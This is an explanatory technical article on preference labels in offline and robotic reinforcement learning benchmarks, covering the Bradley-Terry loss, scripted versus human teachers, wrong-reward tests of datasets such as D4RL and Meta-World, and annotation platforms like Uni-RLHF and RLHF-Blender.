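# Real human preference labels for offline and robotic reinforcement learning benchmarks

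## How preference labels are used, and why benchmarks relied on a program to give them

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, usually a simulated or real robot, from comparisons between pieces of behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which returns a number at every time step, and an algorithm searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a simple formula that roughly captures the goal will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. People can often recognise good behaviour, though, so someone watches two short clips and picks the better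 one, and a neural network learns what to reward from many such choices.

On the standard benchmarks, a program rather than a person has usually given the preference labels, using a reward function that the benchmark's designers had already written.

### From recorded behaviour to a policy

Most of the work with human labels on these benchmarks is offline. In offline reinforcement learning, as Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) define it in *D4RL*, the algorithm learns from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour and has no further access to the environment. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, applied the same restriction to learning the reward. They did not make a robot perform new clips for an annotator. They replayed stretches of the recording. The chain then runs like this:

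1. Researchers take a dataset of states and actions and hide its rewards.
2. They cut out segments, short stretches of usually 25 to 200 time steps, and pair them. Each pair is a query.
3. An annotator watches both segments as video clips and picks the better one or calls them equal. That answer is the label.
4. The researchers train a reward model, a network that gives every time step a score, until its scores agree with the labels as well as possible.
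5. They run the reward model over the whole dataset and write its scores in where the benchmark reward used to be.
6. They run an ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the relabelled data, and out comes a policy.

The fifth step lets researchers use a few hundred labels to score a million recorded steps. It also separates the two kinds of learning, so researchers can attach the same reward model to any offline algorithm, as Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uni-RLHF*. In an example from Shin and colleagues, the dataset recorded a simulated point robot moving between random places on a grid. The annotator preferred segments that went anticlockwise, and the resulting policy circled the whole maze, although no segment in the data contained a complete circuit.

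The original method of Christiano and colleagues was online, meaning that people compared clips of the agent's latest behaviour while the agent kept acting and the reward model kept changing. *PEBBLE* (2021), a later online method, rescores all of the agent's past experience after each change to the reward model. Every online training run produces its own clips and therefore its own queries, whereas offline clips come from a file, so one group can label them once and others can reuse the answers.

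### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

An annotator judges whole segments, but the reward model has to score single steps. Nearly every method bridges that gap with a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ for the score of state $s_t$ and action $a_t$ at step $t$. The probability that an annotator prefers segment A to segment B is then

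$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^A, a_t^A)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^A, a_t^A) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^B, a_t^B)}$$

Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other. Training uses the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gave a high probability to the answer that the annotator actually chose. With $y = 1$ for "A is better", $y = 0$ for "B is better" and $y = 0.5$ for "equal", the loss on one query is

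$$L = -\big[\,y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y)\log P(B \succ A)\,\big]$$

and training lowers its average over all the queries.

For example, the reward model might currently score the three steps of segment A at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which sum to 1.5, and the three steps of segment B at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which sum to 0.5. The exponentials of these sums are 4.48 and 1.65, so $P(A \succ B) = 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65) = 0.73$.

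| Annotator's answer | Loss | Effect of training on the gap between the sums |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.31 | widens it |
| B is better | 1.31 | narrows it, then reverses it |
| Equal | 0.81 | narrows it towards zero |

The formula uses only the sum of the scores in each segment. Even if the robot reached its goal in A's last step, the label doesn't show that, and the correction to the score is the same for all three steps. The network can learn which steps deserve the credit only by comparing many queries. The zero point is also arbitrary, because adding 5 to every score in both segments leaves the probability unchanged.

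A multilayer perceptron (MLP) reward model, a plain feed-forward network, applies the formula as written, scoring each state-action pair separately and adding the scores with equal weight. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) doubted that people judge clips this way, since striking moments sway them and early events affect how they see later ones. Their transformer reward model uses the preceding steps when scoring each step, and it replaces the plain sum with a weighted sum $\sum_t w_t \hat r_t$, whose weights it also learns.

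Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that an annotator answers at random 10% of the time. In the example, this lowers the predicted probability only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.71. The effect is larger when the probability would otherwise be close to 0 or 1, because the assumption keeps it between 5% and 95% and so limits the loss from one careless answer to about 3.

### The benchmarks and how they keep score

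A few task families recur in this work. The first four below belong to D4RL, a collection of simulated tasks and datasets that Fu and colleagues released.

- Locomotion covers Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, simulated figures that have to move forward without falling. "Medium" datasets come from a half-trained policy, "medium-replay" holds everything recorded on the way to that level, and "medium-expert" mixes expert and weaker behaviour in equal parts.
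- In AntMaze a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. The reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else.
- Adroit is a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom that hammers a nail, opens a door, twirls a pen or moves a ball. Some of its datasets hold only 25 human demonstrations.
- In Kitchen a robot arm has to bring several household objects, such as a microwave and a kettle, into a target arrangement. The data are human demonstrations, and in one of the three datasets no recording completes the whole task.
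- Robomimic, from Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, has people steer a robot arm remotely through tasks such as Lift (pick up a cube) and Can (move a drink can to a bin). One experienced operator recorded the 200 "proficient-human" demonstrations for each task, and six operators of mixed skill recorded the 300 "multi-human" ones.
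- *Meta-World* (2019) contains 50 manipulation tasks for a single simulated arm.

Robomimic and Meta-World report the success rate, the share of attempts that complete the task. D4RL reports a normalised score:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}$$

A policy that acts at random scores 0, and the meaning of 100 depends on the task family. For locomotion, 100 is the score of an expert policy trained with a standard online algorithm. For Adroit, it is the score of an expert policy that first copied human demonstrations and then improved by reinforcement learning. AntMaze and Kitchen have no expert policy, and 100 is an estimate of the highest possible score, which makes an AntMaze score close to a success percentage. Scores above 100 are possible.

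Reference experts can change as well. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) still calls D4RL the default offline benchmark, but D4RL's software has gone unmaintained, and Minari has regenerated its tasks on current versions. Minari also offers a separate set of locomotion data whose experts earn 1.34 times the return of D4RL's on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d. A score of 100 is harder to reach on that data, so comparing it with an old D4RL score would be a mistake.

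Papers on preference learning usually also compare against an oracle policy, which is trained with the same algorithm on the benchmark's own reward. The performance gap between the oracle and a policy trained on labels roughly measures how much is lost by using the labels and a reward model instead.

### The scripted teacher

If the benchmark already has a reward function, a program called a scripted teacher can answer the queries. It adds up the reward over each segment and picks the segment with the higher total.

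The program was first used alongside human labelers. Christiano and colleagues paid contractors to compare clips and ran what they called a synthetic oracle for comparison. The contractors took three to five seconds for an average query, and the experiments with human answers took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. That is manageable for a demonstration but a lot for a benchmark, where every method has to run on every task several times. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, allowed up to 20,000 queries per training run on their manipulation tasks and repeated each experiment ten times. At four seconds an answer, one method on one task would need about 220 hours of labeling. They called real human input "prohibitive", which seems right for online methods.

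Besides costing less than human annotators, a scripted teacher makes methods easier to compare. It gives the same answer to the same query in every laboratory, so a difference between two methods can't come from one of them having had a more careful annotator. Because its labels follow a known reward, researchers can also grade a policy by how much of that reward it earns, whereas they can't look up a human annotator's reward function. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) cites objective evaluation and faster experiments as reasons for simulating preferences from the game score. The practice carried over to offline work, where the cost argument is much weaker. *Binary Reward Labeling* (2024), for instance, tests its method on synthetic preferences over pairs of D4RL trajectories.

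Testing on scripted labels is partly circular. A scripted teacher prefers the segment with the larger equal-weight sum of per-step rewards, and the Bradley-Terry model assumes a noisy version of the same rule. An MLP reward model therefore has the right form by construction, so its success on scripted labels is not evidence that this form fits human preferences.

A benchmark's reward for a task can also change. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) documents how a second set of hand-written rewards at some point replaced Meta-World's original ones. In the pick-and-place task, the old reward rose to around 1,200 per step on success, while the new one ranges from 0 to 10. Both sets cover the same 50 tasks, but they may rank two clips differently, so a scripted teacher's labels can depend on which version is installed.

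### B-Pref's imperfect teachers

Lee and colleagues knew that flawless answers were unrealistic, and B-Pref was their attempt to do better without hiring anyone. They put two adjustable constants into the Bradley-Terry formula and applied it to the true reward $r$, so that the teacher prefers A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^A\big)}{\exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^A\big) + \exp\big(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t} r_t^B\big)}$$

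where $H$ is the segment's length. A very large $\beta$ with $\gamma = 1$ gives back the flawless teacher, and $\beta = 0$ gives coin flips. They then changed one thing at a time:

- The noisy teacher has $\beta = 1$. If the scores in the worked example were true rewards, it would pick A 73% of the time.
- The short-sighted teacher has $\gamma = 0.9$, which favours the end of the clip. In a 50-step segment the first step counts for about 0.6% as much as the last.
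- The skipping teacher throws a query away when neither segment earns enough reward.
- The equal teacher answers "equal" when the two totals are close. For both this and skipping, the threshold is a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over a stretch of that length.
- The mistaken teacher works out the correct answer and then reverses it 10% of the time.

Wrong answers from the noisy and mistaken teachers often made the two algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested perform much worse. Skipped questions and "equal" answers did not, and on a hard four-legged walking task the algorithms performed better with them than with flawless labels.

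B-Pref improved on the flawless teacher, but its variants are guesses about how people label. The 10% error rate was a design choice rather than a rate observed in annotators, and B-Pref concedes that each variant "may not exactly model real human behavior". The noise at $\beta = 1$ also depends on the scale of the reward, so multiplying every reward in the example by ten raises the 73% to more than 99.99%. More fundamentally, every variant starts from the benchmark reward and disturbs it, so none can represent an annotator who consistently cares about something the reward leaves out, such as whether a gait looks natural.

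### Scripted, expert and crowd labels

Scripted labels are the answers that such programs compute. Expert labels come from researchers who know the task, often the paper's own authors. Kim and colleagues labelled their queries themselves because they thought that control tasks need better-informed feedback than language tasks do and that crowd workers' answers can be noisy. For the offline datasets, they labelled between 100 and 1,000 queries each, which never took more than two hours of human time. Crowd labels come from paid annotators with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics. Yuan and colleagues recruited about 100 of them, aged 18 to 45 and from many professions, because they thought that unbiased expert feedback is scarce in practice and that labels are more likely to come from cheap non-expert annotation.

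In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argued that a method that copes with many simulated teachers will probably cope with real ones, but they wanted more study of how simulated noise differs from human noise. They had reason to, since the five students who labelled clips for them contradicted the scripted teacher on nearly 40% of answers. Kim and colleagues also found frequent disagreement and concluded that scripted evaluation can mislead. Disagreement alone doesn't settle whether a method that works on scripted labels will work on human ones, because a reward model can average out a lot of random error. Disagreement does much more harm if people depart from the benchmark reward in a consistent direction, or if human labels change which of two methods performs better.

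## Choosing tasks on which the labels can change the result

Human and scripted labels can only lead to different policies if the policy depends on the reward, and on many standard offline datasets it barely does. On D4RL's hopper-medium dataset, one algorithm reaches a normalised score of 84.8 with the benchmark's own reward and 94.0 with a reward of zero at every step. If a policy trained on preference labels scored 90 there, the score would not show whether the labels were careful, careless or random. Two sets of labels that contradicted each other on half the queries might also produce the same score, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that the disagreement was harmless. Choosing a suitable dataset therefore comes before deciding who should give the labels.

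### Good policies from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) report the hopper-medium scores in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced the true reward with three wrong ones: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the true reward with its sign flipped. They ran five offline algorithms on 15 locomotion datasets from D4RL and 15 Meta-World tasks, training about 16,000 policies in all. The table gives normalised scores for ATAC, an algorithm with a strong theoretical guarantee of caution. "Copying" is behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions and ignores rewards.

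| Dataset | Recorded data | Copying | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| hopper-medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| walker2d-medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

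The negated reward penalises the hopper for staying upright and for moving forward. The policy trained on it still stayed upright for an average of 998 steps out of 1,000, while the recorded episodes lasted 457 on average. It also scored far higher than copying the data did, so imitation can't fully explain the result. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, by contrast, the wrong rewards cut the score roughly in half.

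For Meta-World, Li and colleagues generated 110 recordings per task with the benchmark's hand-written controllers and added noise to 100 of the recordings. On the reach task, ATAC succeeded in 86% of attempts with the true reward and in at least 81% with each wrong reward, compared with 59% for copying the recordings.

Two choices in the set-up make these numbers harder to interpret. Li and colleagues tuned the algorithms' settings separately for each wrong reward and picked the settings with the best true score, which favors the wrong rewards. On hopper and walker2d, they also deleted the recorded steps in which the robot falls. The deletion hardly affects ATAC but greatly affects some other algorithms. On walker2d-medium, the score of CQL (conservative Q-learning) drops from 81.4 to 2.0 with zero rewards, but it also drops to 2.1 with the true reward once the falls are deleted, so the drop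 with zero rewards doesn't show how much CQL depends on the reward.

### Why a wrong reward can be enough

Because an offline algorithm can't try actions out, it may greatly overestimate the value of an action missing from the data, and a policy that maximises these estimates would favour the overestimated actions. Offline algorithms therefore tend to be pessimistic, marking down actions that lead outside the data. This produces what Li and colleagues call a survival instinct, in which training favours policies that can stay among the recorded states and actions for a long time, whether or not the reward encourages it.

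With zero rewards on hopper-medium, it works like this:

1. Every path that stays within the data has an estimated value of zero.
2. A fall leads to states with no recordings, and pessimism gives these a negative value.
3. The policy with the highest estimate is therefore one that never falls.
4. In this dataset, the episodes that lasted longest also covered the most ground, so a policy that stays among their states moves forward as well.

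With a negated reward, the algorithm must be more pessimistic to keep hopping. Suppose each step of good hopping earns −3, the worst reward in the data, and the algorithm discounts the future by a factor of 0.99 per step. Hopping forever is then worth −3/(1 − 0.99) = −300, so the algorithm prefers staying up only if it values a fall below −300. ATAC's settings let its estimates sink to twice the worst possible total, which would be −600 here.

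Survival only helps because of the fourth step, which Li and colleagues call a positive data bias. They describe several sources of it. In hopper and walker2d, a fall ends the episode, so bad behaviour leaves short recordings. In goal-reaching tasks, success can act as a final state in which the agent stays forever, whereas failures time out. Expert data have the bias almost by definition, because an agent can stay within the data only by following the expert.

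HalfCheetah has no length effect, because all its episodes last 1,000 steps. In its medium-expert dataset, a policy can survive by imitating recordings that score anywhere from 0 to nearly 100. The medium-replay datasets for hopper and walker2d also offer many ways of surviving, because they mix the behaviour of many policies. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found that with only 200 human labels on hopper-medium-replay, a policy learned to survive by standing still instead of doing the task.

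The theorem behind this account treats offline learning as a constrained problem. Write $\tilde r$ for the wrong reward, $c$ for a cost of 1 whenever a state and action lie outside the data (and 0 otherwise), and $V$ for a policy's expected discounted total. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm then approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c}^{\pi} \le 0$$

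so it does as well as it can on the wrong reward without leaving the data. Apart from technical regularity assumptions, the theorem has three conditions:

- The data cover every state and action that an optimal policy would visit.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough.
- Every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem, for any wrong reward in the set under consideration, is also nearly optimal on the true reward.

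If all three hold, the learned policy is close to optimal and rarely leaves the data. This result depends mostly on the last condition, which is a property of the dataset and task together and is not guaranteed in general. Li and colleagues warn that a dataset can also be biased against what the user wants, in which case even the right reward may fail. So an annotator who prefers a more natural gait may have little influence on a policy if the recordings leave only one way to survive.

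### The 25% degradation test

Preference researchers had noticed the problem two years earlier. To find out which D4RL tasks needed a learned reward, Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021), in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, replaced every reward with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and retrained. Their published comparison uses advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that earned more than expected. With zero rewards, all the weights are equal, so AWR just copies the recorded actions.

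They measured the loss as a percentage of the true-reward return:

$$\text{degradation} = 100 \times \frac{\max\big(\text{true} - \max(\text{average}, \text{zero}, \text{random policy}),\, 0\big)}{|\text{true}|}$$

and set the bar at 25%. Of 17 datasets, they kept five: two Maze2D tasks, in which a ball has to reach a fixed target (46% and 67%), a traffic-merging task (27%), halfcheetah-random (539%) and kitchen-complete (25%). On hopper-medium the average reward produced a slightly higher return than the true one, 1,193 against 1,152, so the degradation was zero. The tasks that passed mostly had random or multi-purpose data. Maze2D's recordings, for instance, travel to randomly chosen places, so surviving within them doesn't bring the ball to any particular target.

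The 539% loss is an artefact of dividing by a very small number, since the true-reward return on halfcheetah-random was only 11.0. In the 2023 version, Shin and colleagues divided instead by the difference between the true-reward return and the lowest of the three alternatives, and lowered the threshold to 20%. Halfcheetah-random then scores 20.0% and barely qualifies.

That version also shows how the weak datasets affect comparisons between methods. Shin and colleagues used scripted labels to test five ways of selecting queries, and rescaled the returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the true reward scores 100. On Maze2D-medium the methods scored from 44 to 86, a large enough spread to distinguish them. On halfcheetah-medium they all scored well, from 94 to 103, but giving every step the average reward scores about 97 there without any labels. The halfcheetah-medium results therefore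 give almost no reason to prefer one method.

A weakness of the test is that its result depends on the algorithm. With the true reward, AWR scored 4,096 on halfcheetah-medium but only 670 on halfcheetah-medium-expert, even though the second dataset contains better behaviour. Results from an algorithm that uses the true reward this poorly can't show how much the reward matters.

### Replay data from Meta-World and DMControl

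Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) built new datasets because of these findings in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, which presents LiRE, a method that asks annotators to place clips in a ranked list. The main collection covers eight Meta-World tasks. For each task, they trained an online agent three times on the true reward, saved everything it did, and stopped when its success rate was near 50%. They checked only every 50,000 steps, so the success rates at stopping ranged from 32% on sweep to 78% on lever-pull. The recordings therefore range from unskilled early attempts to moderate competence. The team made similar datasets for three tasks (hopper-hop, walker-walk and humanoid-walk) from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), another set of simulated robots.

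They also built a "medium-expert" collection for three Meta-World tasks, with 600 recordings per task:

- 50 from an expert controller on the task, and 50 more with different object and goal positions;
- 100 from an expert on a different task;
- 200 from a random policy;
- 200 from a policy that chose the expert's action half the time and a random action otherwise.

They added noise to all of these policies. Including expert recordings from another task was sensible, since a policy can follow them competently and still fail.

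Choi and colleagues then ran the three wrong rewards on every dataset, using IQL (implicit Q-learning), the usual algorithm in offline preference work. On box-close, where the arm has to put a lid on a box, the success rate fell from 93.4% with the true reward to 0.5% with zero rewards. On walker-walk, the return fell from 840 with the true reward to at most 234 with the wrong ones. Li and colleagues had also run IQL on box-close, with their own recordings, and got 58% with the true reward and 54% with zero rewards. The two experiments used the same task and algorithm but differed in their data, their tuning and whether they treated success as a final state. The choice of task alone therefore doesn't determine whether an experiment is a good test of the labels.

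The next table shows how two existing kinds of reward model did on the eight replay datasets with 500 scripted labels. Figures are success rates in percent, and "wrong" is the higher of the rates obtained with the zero and random rewards.

| Task | True | Wrong | MLP reward model | Transformer reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| box-close | 93.4 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| button-press-topdown | 88.3 | 13.0 | 9.6 | 22.9 |
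| button-press-topdown-wall | 56.3 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| dial-turn | 75.4 | 16.1 | 50.2 | 68.7 |
| drawer-open | 100.0 | 25.7 | 98.1 | 88.7 |
| lever-pull | 98.5 | 1.3 | 50.5 | 82.4 |
| sweep | 98.3 | 0.4 | 79.8 | 43.1 |
| sweep-into | 78.8 | 24.7 | 24.8 | 20.5 |

The transformer does much better than the MLP on lever-pull and much worse on sweep. Choi and colleagues also tested two methods that learn a policy from preferences without a reward model, and these beat the MLP on only a few tasks. Doubling the labels to 1,000 raised the MLP's success rate on box-close to only 17%.

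Part of this failure comes from short training, though. When Choi and colleagues trained the MLP reward model for 5,000 passes over the labels instead of 300, its success rate with 500 labels rose from 10% to 32% on box-close, and from almost zero to 25% on button-press-topdown-wall. Poor results on the new datasets can therefore reveal a bad reward model without showing that the method behind it is bad.

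### The wrong-reward check

A researcher can run the same check on any dataset before collecting labels. Train the chosen algorithm on the true reward, on zero rewards and on random rewards, with several random seeds each, and run plain copying as well. Take the best score achieved without the true reward and call it "wrong". Once there is a policy trained on labels, compute

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{learned} - \text{wrong}}{\text{true} - \text{wrong}}$$

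A share of 0 means that the labels added nothing to what the data and the algorithm already supplied, and a share of 1 means that they worked as well as the true reward. Researchers can compute the denominator before anyone labels a clip, and if it is small or negative, the dataset is a poor test of the labels.

The labels can change the result on box-close in the replay collection. The denominator is 93.4 − 0.5 = 92.9 points. The MLP reward model scores 10.3, so it recovers (10.3 − 0.5)/92.9, or 11%. With the same number of labels, LiRE scores 51.5 and recovers 55%. The difference is clear despite the noise between training runs.

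Walker2d-medium-expert is a poor task for testing preference labels because IQL scores almost as well without a reward signal. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, it scores 111.0 with the true reward and 106.2 with zero rewards, a gap of 4.8 points. A policy trained on labels that scored 106.2 would reach 96% of the true-reward score but recover none of the gap. One that scored 108.2 would recover 42% of it, although a two-point difference can easily come from a different random seed or software version.

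The check is also useful on good datasets. On sweep-into, zero rewards give 24.7% success and the MLP reward model gives 24.8%, so the share recovered is about 0.1%, although the 24.8% alone could suggest partial learning. On button-press-topdown, the share is negative.

Li and colleagues propose a related measure, an estimate of the data bias. They divide the best possible return by the difference between that return and the worst of the three wrong-reward results. With 100 as the best possible score, ATAC's results give about 12 for hopper-medium and 1.7 for halfcheetah-medium-expert. Using the worst result suits their question of whether an algorithm can withstand any wrong reward. For judging labels, the best uninformative reward is a better reference, because a method that learned nothing from its labels would be more like the zero reward than the negated one. On walker2d-medium-expert,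 ATAC falls to 72.7 with negated rewards, which makes the reward look important, but it still scores 96.8 with zero rewards.

Researchers should also process the wrong rewards in the same way as the learned ones. A learned reward has no fixed zero point, so researchers rescale the scores. Choi and colleagues rescale learned, true and wrong rewards to between 0 and 1. In a task that ends when the robot falls, a reward that is never negative gives the policy a bonus for staying up, whatever the labels were. Random rewards between 0 and 1 include this bonus but zero rewards don't, which is a good reason to run both.

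### Weak tests among the human-labelled datasets

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* uses human labels for six locomotion datasets, two Adroit pen datasets and two Kitchen datasets. The results from Li and colleagues are enough to calculate the denominator for locomotion. "Without reward" means the best result from zero rewards, random rewards or copying.

| Dataset | ATAC, true | ATAC, without reward | Gap | IQL, true | IQL, without reward | Gap |
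|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 101.5 | 77.2 | 24.3 | 61.0 | 26.7 | 34.3 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 104.2 | 106.4 | −2.2 | 109.2 | 60.5 | 48.7 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 85.7 | 67.2 | 18.5 | 57.7 | 19.3 | 38.4 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 105.9 | 103.0 | 2.9 | 111.0 | 106.2 | 4.8 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 47.4 | 35.9 | 11.5 | 43.7 | 36.1 | 7.6 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 91.5 | 67.9 | 23.6 | 94.8 | 70.8 | 24.0 |

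Walker2d-medium-expert is a weak test with either algorithm, and halfcheetah-medium-replay isn't much better. Hopper-medium-expert is useless with ATAC but looks usable with IQL. The IQL gaps for hopper and walker2d are less certain than they appear, because deleting the falls hurts IQL even with the true reward. On hopper-medium-replay, its score drops from 61.0 to 6.1. The zero and random runs on these tasks therefore probably understate how well IQL can do without a reward. Halfcheetah-medium-expert doesn't have this problem and has a gap of about 24 points with both algorithms, which makes it the safest choice of the six. None of the four hopper and halfcheetah datasets in the table passed the 25% test with AWR, and Shin and colleagues didn't run walker2d.

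The evidence on Kitchen is weak. Degradation was below the threshold on both kitchen-mixed (17%) and kitchen-partial (0%), but the published returns are tiny and have only one decimal. The 17% also doesn't fit the formula, which should give zero for kitchen-mixed because the return was 0.5 with the average reward and 0.3 with the true reward. AWR may be the wrong algorithm for judging these datasets. With the true reward on kitchen-partial, IQL scores 58.8 and CQL only 12.9, so an IQL run on wrong rewards could give a different result.

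Neither Li and colleagues nor Shin and colleagues tested wrong rewards on Adroit, AntMaze or Robomimic, which people have also labelled. The theory suggests that labels may matter little on Robomimic's proficient-human recordings and Adroit's small sets of human demonstrations, which resemble the expert data on which rewards mattered least. Labels should matter more on Robomimic's multi-human recordings, which come from people of mixed skill. On Adroit, noise would also hide a modest difference in scores. IQL with the true reward averages 53.8 on pen-human with a standard deviation of 36.9 across five runs, so the standard error of the mean is about 16 points. On AntMaze, the reward should matter if the recordings lead to many different places, as Maze2D's do. It may matter less if most of them already lead to the goal used in testing, because a policy could then reach that goal by staying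 within the data.

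## Selecting pairs of clips and showing them to annotators

After choosing a dataset, researchers have to select pairs of clips for annotators to compare. Cutting a million recorded steps into 25-step segments gives 40,000 clips and about 800 million possible pairs, of which annotators will compare a few hundred or a few thousand. The choice of pairs, the length of the clips and the permitted answers all affect what a reward model can learn. Some of these effects don't show up with scripted labels, because a program can add up rewards over a clip of any length and distinguish two clips that look identical to a person.

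### The Uni-RLHF platform

The annotation platform that Yuan and colleagues built for Uni-RLHF is a web application that many annotators can use at once. It has five main parts:

1. The data interface loads recordings from D4RL, Atari games, the driving simulator SMARTS and other collections. To add a dataset, a researcher writes three functions, which load the data, sample segments and display them.
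2. The query sampler chooses which segments to show.
3. The user interface plays the clips alongside a description of the task and takes the annotator's answer.
4. The feedback translator converts the answer into a standard format and matches it with its query.
5. A shared database stores the result, so annotators can work in parallel without interfering with each other.

For a comparison, the annotator picks the clip that is more helpful for reaching the task's goal, or answers "equal". The translator encodes the answer as (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5) and stores it with the two segments. The first number is the $y$ in the cross-entropy loss. The same format could hold graded answers. If "A is slightly better" becomes (0.75, 0.25), the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.75, which happens when A's scores sum to about 1.1 more than B's. With a plain "A is better", the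 loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

The platform also supports four other kinds of feedback:

- Attribute feedback asks for a separate comparison on each of several qualities, such as speed, stride and torso height.
- Evaluative feedback is a rating of a single clip, for example good, average or bad.
- Visual feedback marks the objects that matter in an image. A detector draws boxes around all the objects first, and the annotator removes the irrelevant ones.
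- Keypoint feedback marks the decisive moments in a clip, such as picking up a key.

Yuan and colleagues collected comparisons on a large scale, typically 2,000 per dataset, and tried attribute and keypoint feedback in smaller experiments.

In the platform's online mode, the sampler copies pairs from the agent's recent experience into a queue, and annotators answer them while the agent keeps training. When enough new answers have arrived, the system retrains the reward model and rescores the stored experience. Yuan and colleagues used this mode to teach a simulated two-legged walker to do repeated front flips, which are hard to describe in a reward function. The agent explored for 20,000 steps without labels. The sampler then drew 20 random pairs every 10,000 steps, and every 50 new answers triggered an update. After 200 answers, the walker could do several flips in a row. The evidence is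 two filmed examples, with no score and no comparison with another method, so it shows that the online mode works but gives little indication of how many labels it saves.

### RLHF-Blender

*RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar platform from about the same time, which connects an interface, a sampler and a translator to software for training reward models. Annotators can rate a clip with a slider, drag several clips into order, correct an action, demonstrate the task or brush over the important part of an image. The sampler can choose clips at random, choose clips that show gradually better behaviour or pick those on which the reward model does worst, and can switch between these modes during a session. The platform can run online, but its designers prefer recorded data because keeping the agent, the reward model and the annotator synchronised takes careful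 tuning.

Metz and colleagues' main purpose, unlike Uni-RLHF's, was to study the people giving the feedback. Their software logs each answer with a time and a user number, and an experimenter can repeat a question to check whether someone answers it consistently. They suggested using such data to estimate $\beta$, the reliability constant whose value B-Pref assumes for its simulated teachers, and letting it vary with the task, the kind of feedback and the stage of training.

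The RLHF-Blender team had not yet run a large user study in 2023. The code is now public, and the documentation links to both the training library and the interface. In related work on what to ask people, *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies feedback along nine dimensions and proposes seven measures of feedback quality.

A larger experiment by some of the same researchers, reported in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), compared six kinds of feedback in ten environments and found that other kinds often matched or beat comparisons. However, a program generated all of the feedback from the true reward and from expert policies, without annotators. One of the most successful kinds was the average reward for a cluster of similar states and actions, which a person would struggle to supply but a program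 can look up. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what to ask people, and the team left real human feedback to future work.

### Clip length and playback speed

Yuan and colleagues used clips of 200 steps at 50 frames per second for locomotion and AntMaze, and clips of 50 steps at 15 frames per second for Adroit's simulated hand. If each frame shows one step, the clips last 4 and 3.3 seconds respectively. At 50 frames per second, an Adroit clip would last one second, which is probably too short to tell whether the fingers are turning a pen the right way. Watching 2,000 locomotion queries takes at least 2.2 hours, even if both clips play side by side and nobody replays them.

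*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports a similar choice in a study where people rated single clips. The study limited clips to 200 steps because 50-step clips were too short to judge and much longer ones tend to make reward learning harder.

With 200-step clips, the reward model has to divide the credit for one answer across the pair's 400 steps. A long clip is also more likely to contain both good and bad behaviour, which the annotator has to weigh against each other.

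Clip length also affects how certain the Bradley-Terry model predicts annotators will be. Suppose the steps in clip A score 0.01 higher on average than those in clip B. Over 25 steps, their total scores differ by 0.25, and the model predicts that an annotator will choose A 56% of the time. Over 200 steps, the totals differ by 2, and the prediction rises to 88%. Annotators may not become that much more certain by watching longer clips, so pooling labels from clips of very different lengths could be a mistake.

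### The "equal" answer

An "equal" label suits clips that are equally good, because it pushes the two clips' reward totals closer together. But an annotator may also choose "equal" after missing a difference, or because one robot is faster, the other is steadier, and the annotator can't decide which matters more. The stored label is (0.5, 0.5) in every case. Yuan and colleagues told their annotators to choose "equal" only when the written rules for the task didn't settle the comparison. A simulation can avoid the problem by discarding close pairs, as Metz and colleagues did in their 2025 experiments.

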